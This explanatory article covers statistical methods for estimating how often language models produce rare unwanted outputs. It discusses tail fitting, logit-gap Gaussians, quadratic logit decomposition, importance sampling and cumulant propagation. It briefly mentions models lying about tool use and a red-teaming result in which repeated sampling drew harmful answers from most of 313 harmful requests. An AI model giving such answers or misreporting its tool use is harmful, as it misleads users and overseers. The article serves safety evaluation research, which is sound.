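# Estimating rare AI behaviours by fitting the tails of logit and elicitation-score distributions

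## Why a small sample needs an assumed tail

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before a company releases a model, its staff run it on test inputs and count how often it does something they do not want, such as explaining how to make a poison or lying about having used a tool. Counting works for behaviours that occur once in a hundred inputs, but not for those that occur once in a hundred million. These rarer behaviours still matter because ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure quoted in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). That is about a hundred million messages an hour, so a behaviour that rare could still occur about once an hour.

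One response is to fit a tail. For each test input, the evaluator records a number that measures how close the model came to the behaviour. The evaluator then assumes that these numbers follow a curve of known shape, fits the curve, and estimates the probability of the rare event from its tail, where there are no data. Researchers have proposed several estimators of this kind for language models. They differ in what they measure and which curve they fit, but all rely on an assumption that the evaluator can only partly check against the sample.

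### The limit of counting

If a behaviour has probability p on each of n independent inputs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. With n = 1,000, that chance is 0.999 if p is one in a million and 0.999999999 if p is one in a trillion, so an evaluator who never sees the behaviour learns almost nothing about which is true. Yet at 2.5 billion messages a day, the one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day and the one-in-a-trillion behaviour about once in 400 days. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ to make the same point that the observed frequency is almost always zero when p is far below 1/n.

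If a behaviour has probability p per sample, the chance of seeing no hits in n samples is about e^(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so n clean samples exclude, with 95% confidence, any probability above about 3/n. A thousand clean samples therefore bound the failure rate at about three in a thousand, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million. Measuring the rate takes more samples than bounding it. The relative error of a count is roughly 1/√(np), which is about 30% with ten hits and 10% with a hundred. Liu and colleagues estimate that measuring the probability of a 10⁻⁵ event takes around a million samples, which would give about ten hits on average.

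Large companies face this limit too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and grades the new answers. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and committed in advance to detecting new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the method's lower limit as one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would not appear in about nine out of ten samples of a million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew.

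### Sampling from the tail instead

The standard form of that idea is importance sampling, which means drawing from a distribution in which the event is common and then reweighting to recover its true probability. Write p(x) for the probability of x under the original distribution and q(x) for its probability under the substitute. Then

Pr(event under p) = average, over draws x from q, of [p(x) / q(x)] × 1(event occurs at x),

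where the last factor is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Say the event has probability one in a million under p, and the evaluator finds a q that raises it to one in a hundred. Ten thousand draws from q now yield about a hundred hits. Each hit counts on average for 1/10,000 of a hit, and the estimate comes out near 10⁻⁶, with an error of perhaps 10% if the weights are all of similar size. The one strict condition is that q must give some probability to everything that p can produce. If it gives none to some way of misbehaving, the estimate silently omits that way.

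Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled from models they had altered to give harmful answers more readily, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Other methods approach the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, pick out roughly the most severe tenth of responses, generate more inputs like the ones that produced them, and repeat. Six stages that each keep one in ten can reach events with a probability of one in a million. Liu and colleagues pause the model while it writes an answer, copy the promising fragments, discard some of the rest, and adjust the weights so that the final estimate stays unbiased.

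All of these methods need inputs that trigger the behaviour. If nobody can find one, the weighted average is zero. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a plain-language account from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed so that no one can feasibly work backwards from an output to an input. Searching for an input with a given hash is therefore hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by assuming that the output is random. This is the best theoretical argument for fitting tails, though in Wu and Hilton's experiments, on small models and ordinary tokens, importance sampling beat the methods that fit a distribution.

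### Measuring how close the model came

Counting misbehaviours discards information, because an input on which the model almost misbehaved and an input on which it came nowhere near both count as "no". If the evaluator can record a continuous quantity instead, a thousand inputs give a thousand different numbers, and their spread carries some information about values higher than any of them.

The evaluator wants to estimate the survival function S(s), the probability that the quantity exceeds s. The sample gives a direct estimate of S(s) when many observations exceed s. The estimate is rough for probabilities down to about 1/n, where n is the sample size, and the sample gives no direct estimate below that. The evaluator therefore picks a family of curves, fits it to the observations, and extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the largest observation. Two quite different problems in the literature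 call for this extrapolation.

In Wu and Hilton's problem the model is deterministic and the inputs are random. A language model turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the last of these lists, the pre-unembedding activation, into logits: one score for each token the model could output next. In the models that Wu and Hilton used, the last activation has 512 numbers and there are 48,262 logits. Normally the program converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Wu and Hilton instead always take the token with the largest logit, a rule known as argmax sampling, so that the same input always gives the same output. They then draw inputs from a specified distribution (random hexadecimal strings, for instance, or random English words) and ask how often one chosen target token comes out on top. With Mᵢ(x)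 for the logit of token i on input x and t for the target token, the unknown is

Pr over random x of [Mₜ(x) > Mᵢ(x) for every other token i].

The continuous quantity could be the distance by which the target's logit fell short of the largest one, or the whole activation.

Estimating the probability of a single token is a useful test problem because the right answer is available. The token itself is not a concern, and Wu and Hilton say that a filter would take care of it. For each model and input distribution, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and used the observed frequencies as ground-truth probabilities. They kept target tokens with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimator only 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000). With that budget, counting would produce an average of 0.66 hits for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest. Even the reference values are imprecise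 at the bottom of the range, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which leaves its measured probability uncertain by about half.

The other problem comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper in which the model samples its answers at random, as it does in ordinary use. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. For a query that the model nearly always refuses, this may be tiny without being zero. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. Only 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer when the model always chose the likeliest token, but 74% drew at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

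Queries differ in their elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger sits with the highest. Jones and colleagues therefore ask how high the elicitation probability gets among many queries. They work with the tail quantile Q(n), the value that only one query in n exceeds. An evaluator with 1,000 test queries can read Q(100) off the data with some confidence and Q(1,000) with very little. For a deployment of 100,000 queries the relevant figure is Q(100,000), and the evaluator has to extrapolate to it. (Q(n) is itself only a guide to the worst case. The highest value among n random queries exceeds it about 63% of the time.)

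Both problems use the same kind of curve, which relates a threshold to the probability of passing it. Wu and Hilton fix the threshold at the point where the target token's logit becomes the highest and estimate the probability of passing it, while Jones and colleagues fix the probability at 1/n and estimate the threshold.

### What the choice of curve decides

Three textbook distributions, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, show how much depends on the tail's shape. The normal distribution's tail shrinks by a larger factor with each further unit of distance from the mean. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back, so its tail shrinks by a constant factor with each unit. The tail of the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom shrinks roughly as the inverse fifth power of distance, which is eventually much slower than either.

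The probability of exceeding 6 is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the normal, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the Laplace and 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the rescaled Student-t. The Laplace and Student-t probabilities are each more than 100,000 times the normal probability.

A thousand draws from each would contain, on average, this many values above a given point:

| Values above | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
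| 1 | 159 | 122 | 127 |
| 2 | 23 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Above 2, the counts differ by little more than chance. Above 3, the normal distribution starts to look wrong for data from the other two, and a formal test on all thousand values would very probably reject it. But an evaluator who skips that test and fits a normal curve using only the sample mean and standard deviation will get much the same curve from all three samples, because the three distributions have the same mean and variance, and will report an estimate near one in a billion each time.

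The Laplace and the Student-t are harder to tell apart, at least in the tail of the sample, because they have nearly the same counts above 3 and above 4. They differ most clearly at the centre, where the Laplace has a sharp peak, with about 132 of its thousand values within 0.1 of zero, against 98 for the Student-t. A statistical test might well detect that difference and choose correctly between the two, but its choice of tail would be based on values near the centre. The probability of exceeding 10 is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the Laplace and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the Student-t, about seventy times as high.

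The quantiles also differ. One draw in a million exceeds 4.8 under the normal, 9.3 under the Laplace and 19 under the Student-t.

The choice of tail matters because the quantities inside language models are not known to follow a normal distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) cites earlier findings that activations are heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers. A normal distribution fitted to heavy-tailed data underestimates the probability of extreme values.

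An estimate from a fitted tail depends on the shape the method assumes, so a reader needs to know what that shape is, why it is expected, and how far beyond the data it has been checked. The reason for expecting it might be a theorem about maxima, a finding about how models behave, or only that the curve is convenient. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on query sets at most three orders of magnitude larger than the sample. They expect the method to carry over to billions of queries, which they say "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the procedure to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly,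 and readings taken above that layer don't reveal it.

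## A Gaussian fitted to the gap between two logits

The simplest tail to fit is a normal one. On each input, the evaluator records how far the target token's logit fell short of the largest logit. They then fit a normal distribution to these gaps by estimating its mean and standard deviation, and calculate how much of the curve lies at or beyond zero, where the target token would have the largest logit. Wu and Hilton call this method Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) and meant it as a baseline. In their tests it did barely better than assigning every target token the same probability. How strongly this result counts against the normal curve depends on how they ran and scored the tests.

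### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers, all trained on web text and Python code. Gabriel Wu, the benchmark's first author, lists the eight input distributions in the undergraduate thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025).

| Name | Tokens | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
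| hex | 33 | Random hexadecimal strings |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces run together, as in Python names |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending with a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English word pieces and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish word pieces |
| icl | 29 | "A for", "R for", "C for" and so on, each followed by a random word with that initial, ending with a random letter and "for" |

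Each token is drawn independently, so the english inputs are common word pieces in random order, not sentences. Independence makes the probability of any input the product of its token probabilities, which is convenient for importance sampling. GLD does not need independence, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that GLD would run unchanged on, for example, text written by another language model.

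For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton randomly picked up to 256 targets from the tokens with recorded frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, for at most 6,144 test cases. The rarest tokens appear only a handful of times in the 2³² reference runs, so chance affects which of them qualify. A token must appear at least five times to reach a recorded frequency of 10⁻⁹, but one with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would still do so about one time in fifteen.

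Wu and Hilton chose a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls so that counting would nearly always fail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) turns n samples into n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion at this budget, so it could in principle reach even the rarest targets.

### Scoring an estimate

Squared error would be a poor score here. An estimate of 10⁻⁵ for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰, though it is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Wu and Hilton instead use a measure based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. For a ground-truth probability p and an estimate q,

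loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q equals p and depends only on the ratio between them. It is 1.4 when the estimate is ten times too high and 6.7 when it is ten times too low. For a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94.

Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that someone unsure of p minimises their average loss by reporting their expected value of p. This is because the average loss is E[p]/q + ln q plus terms that do not involve q, which is smallest when q = E[p].

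The best single guess for a whole set of tokens is therefore their mean probability. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, that guess is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and its average loss is about 2.4. An estimator that cannot distinguish between targets would score roughly the same. Errors in the reference values matter far less. They would give even a perfect estimator a loss of a little over 0.1 on the rarest tokens, but only about 0.01 on average over the same range.

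Several methods often return an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore pass each estimate x through a calibration curve,

x → a·xᶜ + b,

and choose a, b and c to minimise the loss against the known probabilities. On a log scale, a shifts the estimates and c stretches them, while b sets a floor. Each method gets its own curve for each input distribution. To avoid rewarding a curve for memorising its answers, Wu and Hilton score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

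Counting returns zero for almost every target, so calibration turns its estimates into a constant. ARC therefore treats the score of the best constant as the score of naive sampling. The calibration also uses the true probabilities of many similar tokens, which nobody has for a real behaviour too rare to observe. Parulekar and Liu later argued for a different evaluation.

Two importance-sampling methods beat both GLD and QLD on this benchmark. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples each position independently but favours tokens that are likely to raise the target's logit. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp(score/T), where the score is a gradient-based approximation of how much that token would raise the logit at that position, and T is a tunable constant. The scores depend on the inputs sampled and the inputs on the scores, so the algorithm refines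 both over many rounds and averages the resulting estimates. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead weights whole inputs by exp(target logit/T), so it can account for interactions between tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change so that it visits inputs in the right proportions. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, perhaps because ITGIS's linear approximation is less accurate for larger models.

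### From gap to probability

With Mᵢ(x) again for the logit of token i and t for the target, GLD records

Δ(x) = Mₜ(x) − maxᵢ Mᵢ(x)

on every sampled input, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values. The estimate is the probability that a normal variable with that mean and deviation is at least zero.

Wu's thesis and ARC's account both take the maximum over all tokens, including the target. The gap is then zero when the target has the largest logit and negative otherwise, so it can never be positive, even though GLD fits a normal curve that extends past zero and is supposed to measure that part of the tail. Leaving the target out of the maximum fixes this, because the gap is then positive when the target has the largest logit. In practice the choice hardly affects the fit, because the two definitions differ only on those inputs, and even the most common targets have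 the largest logit on fewer than one in 65,536 inputs on average.

Suppose the gap has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Zero is then 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the normal tail gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the standard deviation is 10% smaller, at 2.25, zero is 5.33 standard deviations above the mean and the probability falls by a factor of 16, to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Despite this sensitivity, if GLD is wrong by a factor of ten, the error comes from assuming a normal shape, not from measuring the width imprecisely. With 65,536 draws from a true normal distribution, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 0.3%. Together with the error in the mean, this moves the estimate in the example by only about 7%.

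Wu and Hilton did not score the plain normal tail, however. They used

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

with a, b, c and ε fitted to minimise the loss across the target tokens of each input distribution. The formula follows the normal density, which has nearly the same form as the tail probability far from the mean. For an exact normal tail between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a would be 0.71, b would lie between about −2.4 and −2.7, and the other two constants would be zero. A smaller a has the same effect as widening every token's curve by a common factor. The constant c sets a floor, and ε stops the formula from misbehaving when σ is tiny.

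GLD's average losses were 2.36, 2.50 and 2.48 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, against 2.49, 2.59 and 2.62 for the best constant. On the one-layer model, GLD's loss is what an estimator would get if it were always 28 times too high, compared with 32 times for the best constant's loss.

The fitted constants make this result worse for GLD than it first appears. If the gaps were not normal but all had the same shape, differing from token to token only in mean and width, the true probability would be a fixed function of μ/σ, the distance from the mean to zero in standard deviations. The four constants could then be adjusted to approximate that function. Even if the common shape were a Laplace distribution, a curve of this form could stay within about a factor of two of the truth from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and an estimator that accurate would score far below 2.4. Different tokens therefore seem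 to have gaps of different shapes, and μ/σ carries little information about which tokens win more often. Tails that are heavier or lighter than normal are probably not the whole problem.

### When the gap should be normal

The usual reason to expect a normal distribution is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is approximately normal if no small group of them dominates. The theorem might apply to a logit, which in these models is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the last activation. The difference between two fixed logits is also a weighted sum of these numbers, so every such difference would be exactly normal if the activation vector were jointly normal.

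The gap in GLD is measured from the largest logit, which belongs to different tokens on different inputs. The maximum of many normal variables is not normal, but an artificial case suggests that this need not cause a serious error. Suppose all 48,262 logits were independent draws from the same normal distribution. By symmetry, each token would then have the largest logit with probability 1/48,262, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Measured in standard deviations of a single logit, the gap would have a mean of about −4.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.04. A normal tail with those values gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, an error of about 15%, which is small on a benchmark where estimates are wrong by factors of ten.

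The weak point is the assumption that many small influences add up, because a single input token can change a language model's prediction a lot. In the earlier example, the gap has mean −12 and standard deviation 2.5. Suppose that one input in 10,000 contains a token that raises the average gap to −4. The target wins on 5.5% of those inputs, which adds 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ to its overall probability and brings the true total to about 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. These inputs are too rare to change the overall mean or standard deviation noticeably, so GLD still gives an estimate of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, roughly an eighth of the true value. A sample of 65,536 would contain six or seven of these inputs, but GLD loses that evidence by reducing the sample to a mean and a standard deviation.

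Wu's thesis suggests that real activations have this kind of problem. In exploratory work, he tried to track means and covariances through the language models layer by layer, using normal approximations. The estimates were poor, which he attributes to the activations being "highly non-Gaussian", especially when the inputs came from a small number of possibilities.

ARC has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, according to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. In these networks, the normal approximation has a theoretical justification and researchers can calculate the deviations from it. In the online thread *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a reply that refers to "our agenda" calls the language-model benchmark a negative, though not conclusive, result for that agenda because the method the agenda inspired did worse than the baseline.

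### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one particular multilayer perceptron (MLP) over normally distributed inputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the benchmark.) They do this from the network's weights, without running any inputs through it. The weights are random but fixed. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each entry. In the main experiments that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

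Before the ReLU, each entry of a layer is a sum

Zᵢ = Σⱼ WᵢⱼXⱼ

over the n entries of the layer before, where n is the network's width. The random weights have a typical size of about 1/√n, so each term contributes roughly 1/n of the variance and none dominates. By the central limit theorem Z should be close to normal when n is large, even though the Xⱼ, which have just been through a ReLU, are not. A better-known theorem says that the output of a wide network on a fixed input is nearly normal over the random choice of weights. GLD needs something different, because its weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. That is also the case that Wu and colleagues analyse.

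The paper uses cumulants to measure how close a distribution is to normal. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance. The third, E[(X − μ)³], measures asymmetry. The fourth, E[(X − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, is positive for distributions with heavier tails than the normal. Sets of variables also have joint cumulants, the simplest of which is covariance. All cumulants from the third order onwards are zero for a normal distribution, so nonzero values show a departure from it. For networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that high-order cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. A single unit's fourth cumulant, for example, shrinks at least about as fast as 1/n.

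Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K, starting with those of the input and updating them layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix W is easy and introduces no new error, because a vector with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ becomes one with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants transform in the same way, with more copies of W.

The activation function is harder. Here Wu and colleagues use Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. They write the activation function as a weighted sum of these polynomials, with weights that are averages under the normal curve, and keep only the terms they need. Take two units with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, and suppose they are jointly normal. After the ReLU, their covariance is

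c/4 + 0.08c² + smaller terms.

In a random network of width 256, covariances between different units are typically around 1/16, so c/4 is nearly the whole answer.

The shortcut fails for a unit's covariance with itself, which is its variance. In this case c = 1, and the first term gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.34. This error does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately, using Hermite expansions of powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. Without these two adjustments, the method's error stopped falling with width, and the method performed worse than sampling.

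With them, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ for a fixed number of layers. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four, when both used the same number of arithmetic operations. They often did worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody had optimised the code.

### Rare events in a random network

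Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event, the input exceeding 3. This resembles Wu and Hilton's problem, except that it involves checking a single number against a threshold instead of comparing thousands of logits.

The same Hermite expansion shows how a small departure from normality changes the tail. For a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant κ₃, the leading correction is

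Pr(Z > s) ≈ (normal tail beyond s) + (κ₃/6)(s² − 1)φ(s),

where φ is the normal density. At s = 4.8, the distance in the GLD example, the normal tail is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. A third cumulant of only 0.05 adds 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ and nearly doubles the estimate. On a histogram, this distribution would look normal. Relative to the normal tail, the correction grows roughly as the cube of s, so a departure that makes no visible difference near the centre can decide the answer far out.

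The correction can also fail. If κ₃ were −0.1 in the same example, the corrected probability would be negative, which is a sign that the omitted terms matter. Adding cumulants extends the range over which a normal-based estimate works, but does not make it reliable arbitrarily far into the tail.

Wu and colleagues ran the threshold test on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the third order. They gave ordinary sampling a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. Counting occurrences in that many samples can't usefully estimate probabilities much below 1/5,695, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁶. It outperformed every baseline down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than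 always estimating zero.

One of the baselines is close to GLD. It used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the number compared with the threshold, then calculated the probability from a normal tail. For probabilities below 1/5,695, it was more accurate than counting or always answering zero, but less accurate than a version that also estimated the third cumulant from samples. That version was in turn less accurate than cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues also tried the normal tail with a mean and variance from cumulant propagation, and the results were about the same, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants.

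This is the strongest evidence against relying on a normal tail, because it comes from the most favourable setting. The inputs are normal, the weights are random and the layers are fairly wide, so there is a good theoretical reason to expect a normal distribution. Even so, a normal curve with the right mean and variance estimates the tail less accurately than one with a small correction for skew. In theory, the distribution as a whole approaches the normal as the width grows. GLD relies on a much stronger condition, that the two agree about five standard deviations from the mean at a particular width.

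### Trained transformers

Cumulant propagation cannot yet repair GLD on language models, because its guarantees depend on random weights and trained weights are not random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a normal approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but in a trained network particular higher-order deviations can become much more important. For instance, a network that has learned to react to a specific combination of five tokens may depend on a joint cumulant of order five or more, which an algorithm that stops at order three would drop. Tracking every high-order cumulant is not a solution either, because each additional order multiplies their number by roughly the network's width.

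Wu and colleagues have some evidence from networks partway through training. They used their estimates to train a small MLP to imitate another, following the gradient of the estimated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the weights' growing structure may be the reason, but they also note that their estimates have a consistent bias, while sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

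Cumulant propagation also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution. The paper lists as an open problem the case where the evaluator can only draw examples, and user queries fall into this case. GLD can still be applied there because it needs only samples and logits. It takes its mean and variance from the real model, though the estimates it makes from them may be poor. The method for MLPs also does not cover a transformer's attention layers, which multiply activations by one another.

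Depth makes estimation harder even when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would then multiply the error by about 500 when K = 3. ARC has set this problem as a public challenge. *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, a write-up by the entrant Cipo, gives the terms as 32 layers of width 256 and a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

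For trained networks, ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order deviations to track, and updating that advice with every training step. The estimator would then treat the weights as partly structured and partly random, and apply the normal approximation only to the random part. ARC expects this to be much harder than the random case. It also doubts that the idea works as stated in the version where the advice is a compressed description of the weights. If the network begins by computing a hard-to-invert function of its own weights, the estimator may need a description of that function's output, which it could not easily get from a compressed copy of the weights.

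## Recombining activation components as if they were independent

GLD reduces each activation to the gap between two logits. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the other tail-fitting method that Wu and Hilton tested, keeps the whole activation. It splits every sampled activation into two parts and pairs each first part with each second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It then counts the synthetic activations that would make the model output the target token.

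"Quadratic" refers to the n² pairs, not to a quadratic curve. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, so that knowing one would reveal nothing about the other, but it does not assume that the activations follow a normal distribution or any other named one. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains that the method grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The Gaussian fit missed the tails, but it had let the researchers split the logits into two pieces. This turned out to be its main benefit, and they kept the split when they dropped the Gaussian.

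### From n activations to n²

The evaluator first runs the model on n random inputs and records the pre-unembedding activation v each time. In these models v is a list of 512 numbers, which have different spreads and tend to move together. Whitening removes both features. With μ for the average activation and Σ for the covariance matrix, the evaluator finds a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ and computes

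u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The whitened activations u have mean zero and variance one in every direction, and their components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

Next the evaluator needs a direction along which to split the whitened activations. Wu and Hilton define the acceptance region, S, as the set of whitened activations that give the target token the largest logit. They look for the point of S nearest the origin and take the direction from the origin to that point. If the whitened activations were normal, their density would depend only on distance from the origin, so the nearest point of S would also be the most likely. They use the normal assumption only to choose the direction. If the two parts are independent, a poor direction makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

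The method searches for the point in S nearest the origin. Each of the 48,261 other tokens excludes the points on one side of a hyperplane, where its logit is higher than the target's. At each step, the search picks at random a token whose logit is higher than the target's and moves the point the shortest distance that makes the two logits equal. If the target has the highest logit, the search instead shrinks the point's coordinates by 1%, which moves it towards the origin. After 200 steps, the search stops at the next point that lies in S.

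With d for the unit vector in the chosen direction, each whitened activation splits into

a = (d·u)d and b = u − a.

The part a lies along a single line, so one number describes it, and b contains the other 511 dimensions. QLD's estimate is

(1/n²) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ lies in S.

Checking 4.3 billion pairs, each against 48,261 rivals, would take far more computation than running the model 65,536 times. QLD avoids this because S is convex, so the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. S is convex because each logit is a linear function of the activation, which means S is defined by 48,261 linear inequalities, one for each rival. For a fixed b, the values of a that land in S therefore form a single interval, which may be empty. QLD calculates the ends of this interval for each b, then uses a sorted list to count the recorded values of a between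 them. Each lookup in the list of 65,536 values takes about 16 comparisons. The total computation grows roughly in proportion to n, and most of it goes into running the model.

Suppose, for example, that four activations have values along d of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 2.5. Given the rest of each activation, the value along d must be at least 3.1, 2.0, 4.4 and 2.7 respectively for the target token to have the highest logit. None of the four activations meets its own requirement, so counting returns zero. QLD pairs every value with every requirement and returns 1/16, because one of the 16 pairs lies in S: the fourth activation's value of 2.5 meets the second's requirement of 2.0.

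QLD extrapolates only by combining sampled values of a and b, never by creating more extreme values of either, so if no pair produces the target behaviour, the estimate is zero. Wu's thesis describes an attempt to avoid such zeros by replacing one of the two parts with a fitted normal distribution, but this performed worse than QLD. The thesis also notes that a split into k parts would produce nᵏ synthetic activations, but the sorting shortcut requires exactly two parts, one of them one-dimensional.

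### How much the pairing can gain

Even if the two parts are independent, QLD helps only when both contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with three scenarios in which two independent standard normal variables replace a and b. The middle column shows roughly how many samples QLD needs to get a nonzero estimate consistently, where p is the probability of the event. The last column gives this number when p is one in a billion.

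| The target wins when | Samples needed | If p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| a > 10 | p⁻¹ | 1,000,000,000 |
| a + b > 10√2 | p^(−1/2) | about 32,000 |
| a + 2b > 10√5 | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |

All three exponents come from one short calculation. Write the condition as αa + βb > t, with α² + β² = 1, so that its probability is roughly exp(−t²/2). The largest of n standard normal draws is about √(2 ln n). QLD's best pair combines the largest a with the largest b and so reaches about (α + β)√(2 ln n). Setting this equal to t gives

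n ≈ p^(−1/(α + β)²).

When only a contributes, α + β is 1 and QLD needs as many samples as counting. When a and b contribute equally, α + β is √2 and the exponent halves.

With a budget of 65,536, QLD can therefore reach the benchmark's rarest targets only if the split is close to even. With fewer samples than the formula requires, its estimate is still right on average, but usually zero and occasionally much too high, because a single extreme b can form successful pairs with many values of a.

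Since b has 511 dimensions and a has one, b would mostly determine whether the target token wins for most choices of direction. Wu and Hilton say informally that the chosen direction should be d/2 times as important as the average one, where d is the number of dimensions. In these models, d/2 is 256. They tried several candidates, including the target token's own column of the unembedding matrix, before settling on the shortest vector. With that choice, a can dominate instead. If only one rival token mattered, S would be everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the shortest vector would be perpendicular to that boundary. Then a alone would determine whether the target won, as in the first row of the table, and QLD would be no better than counting. QLD improves on counting only because many rivals compete with the target and their logits also vary with b.

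### The presumption of independence

Wu and Hilton call QLD's central step a presumption of independence, following 2022 work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. This means treating two quantities as independent, and multiplying their probabilities, when there is no known reason for them to be related. Mathematicians often reason this way about statements they cannot prove. Wu's thesis gives one example where it works and another where it fails badly.

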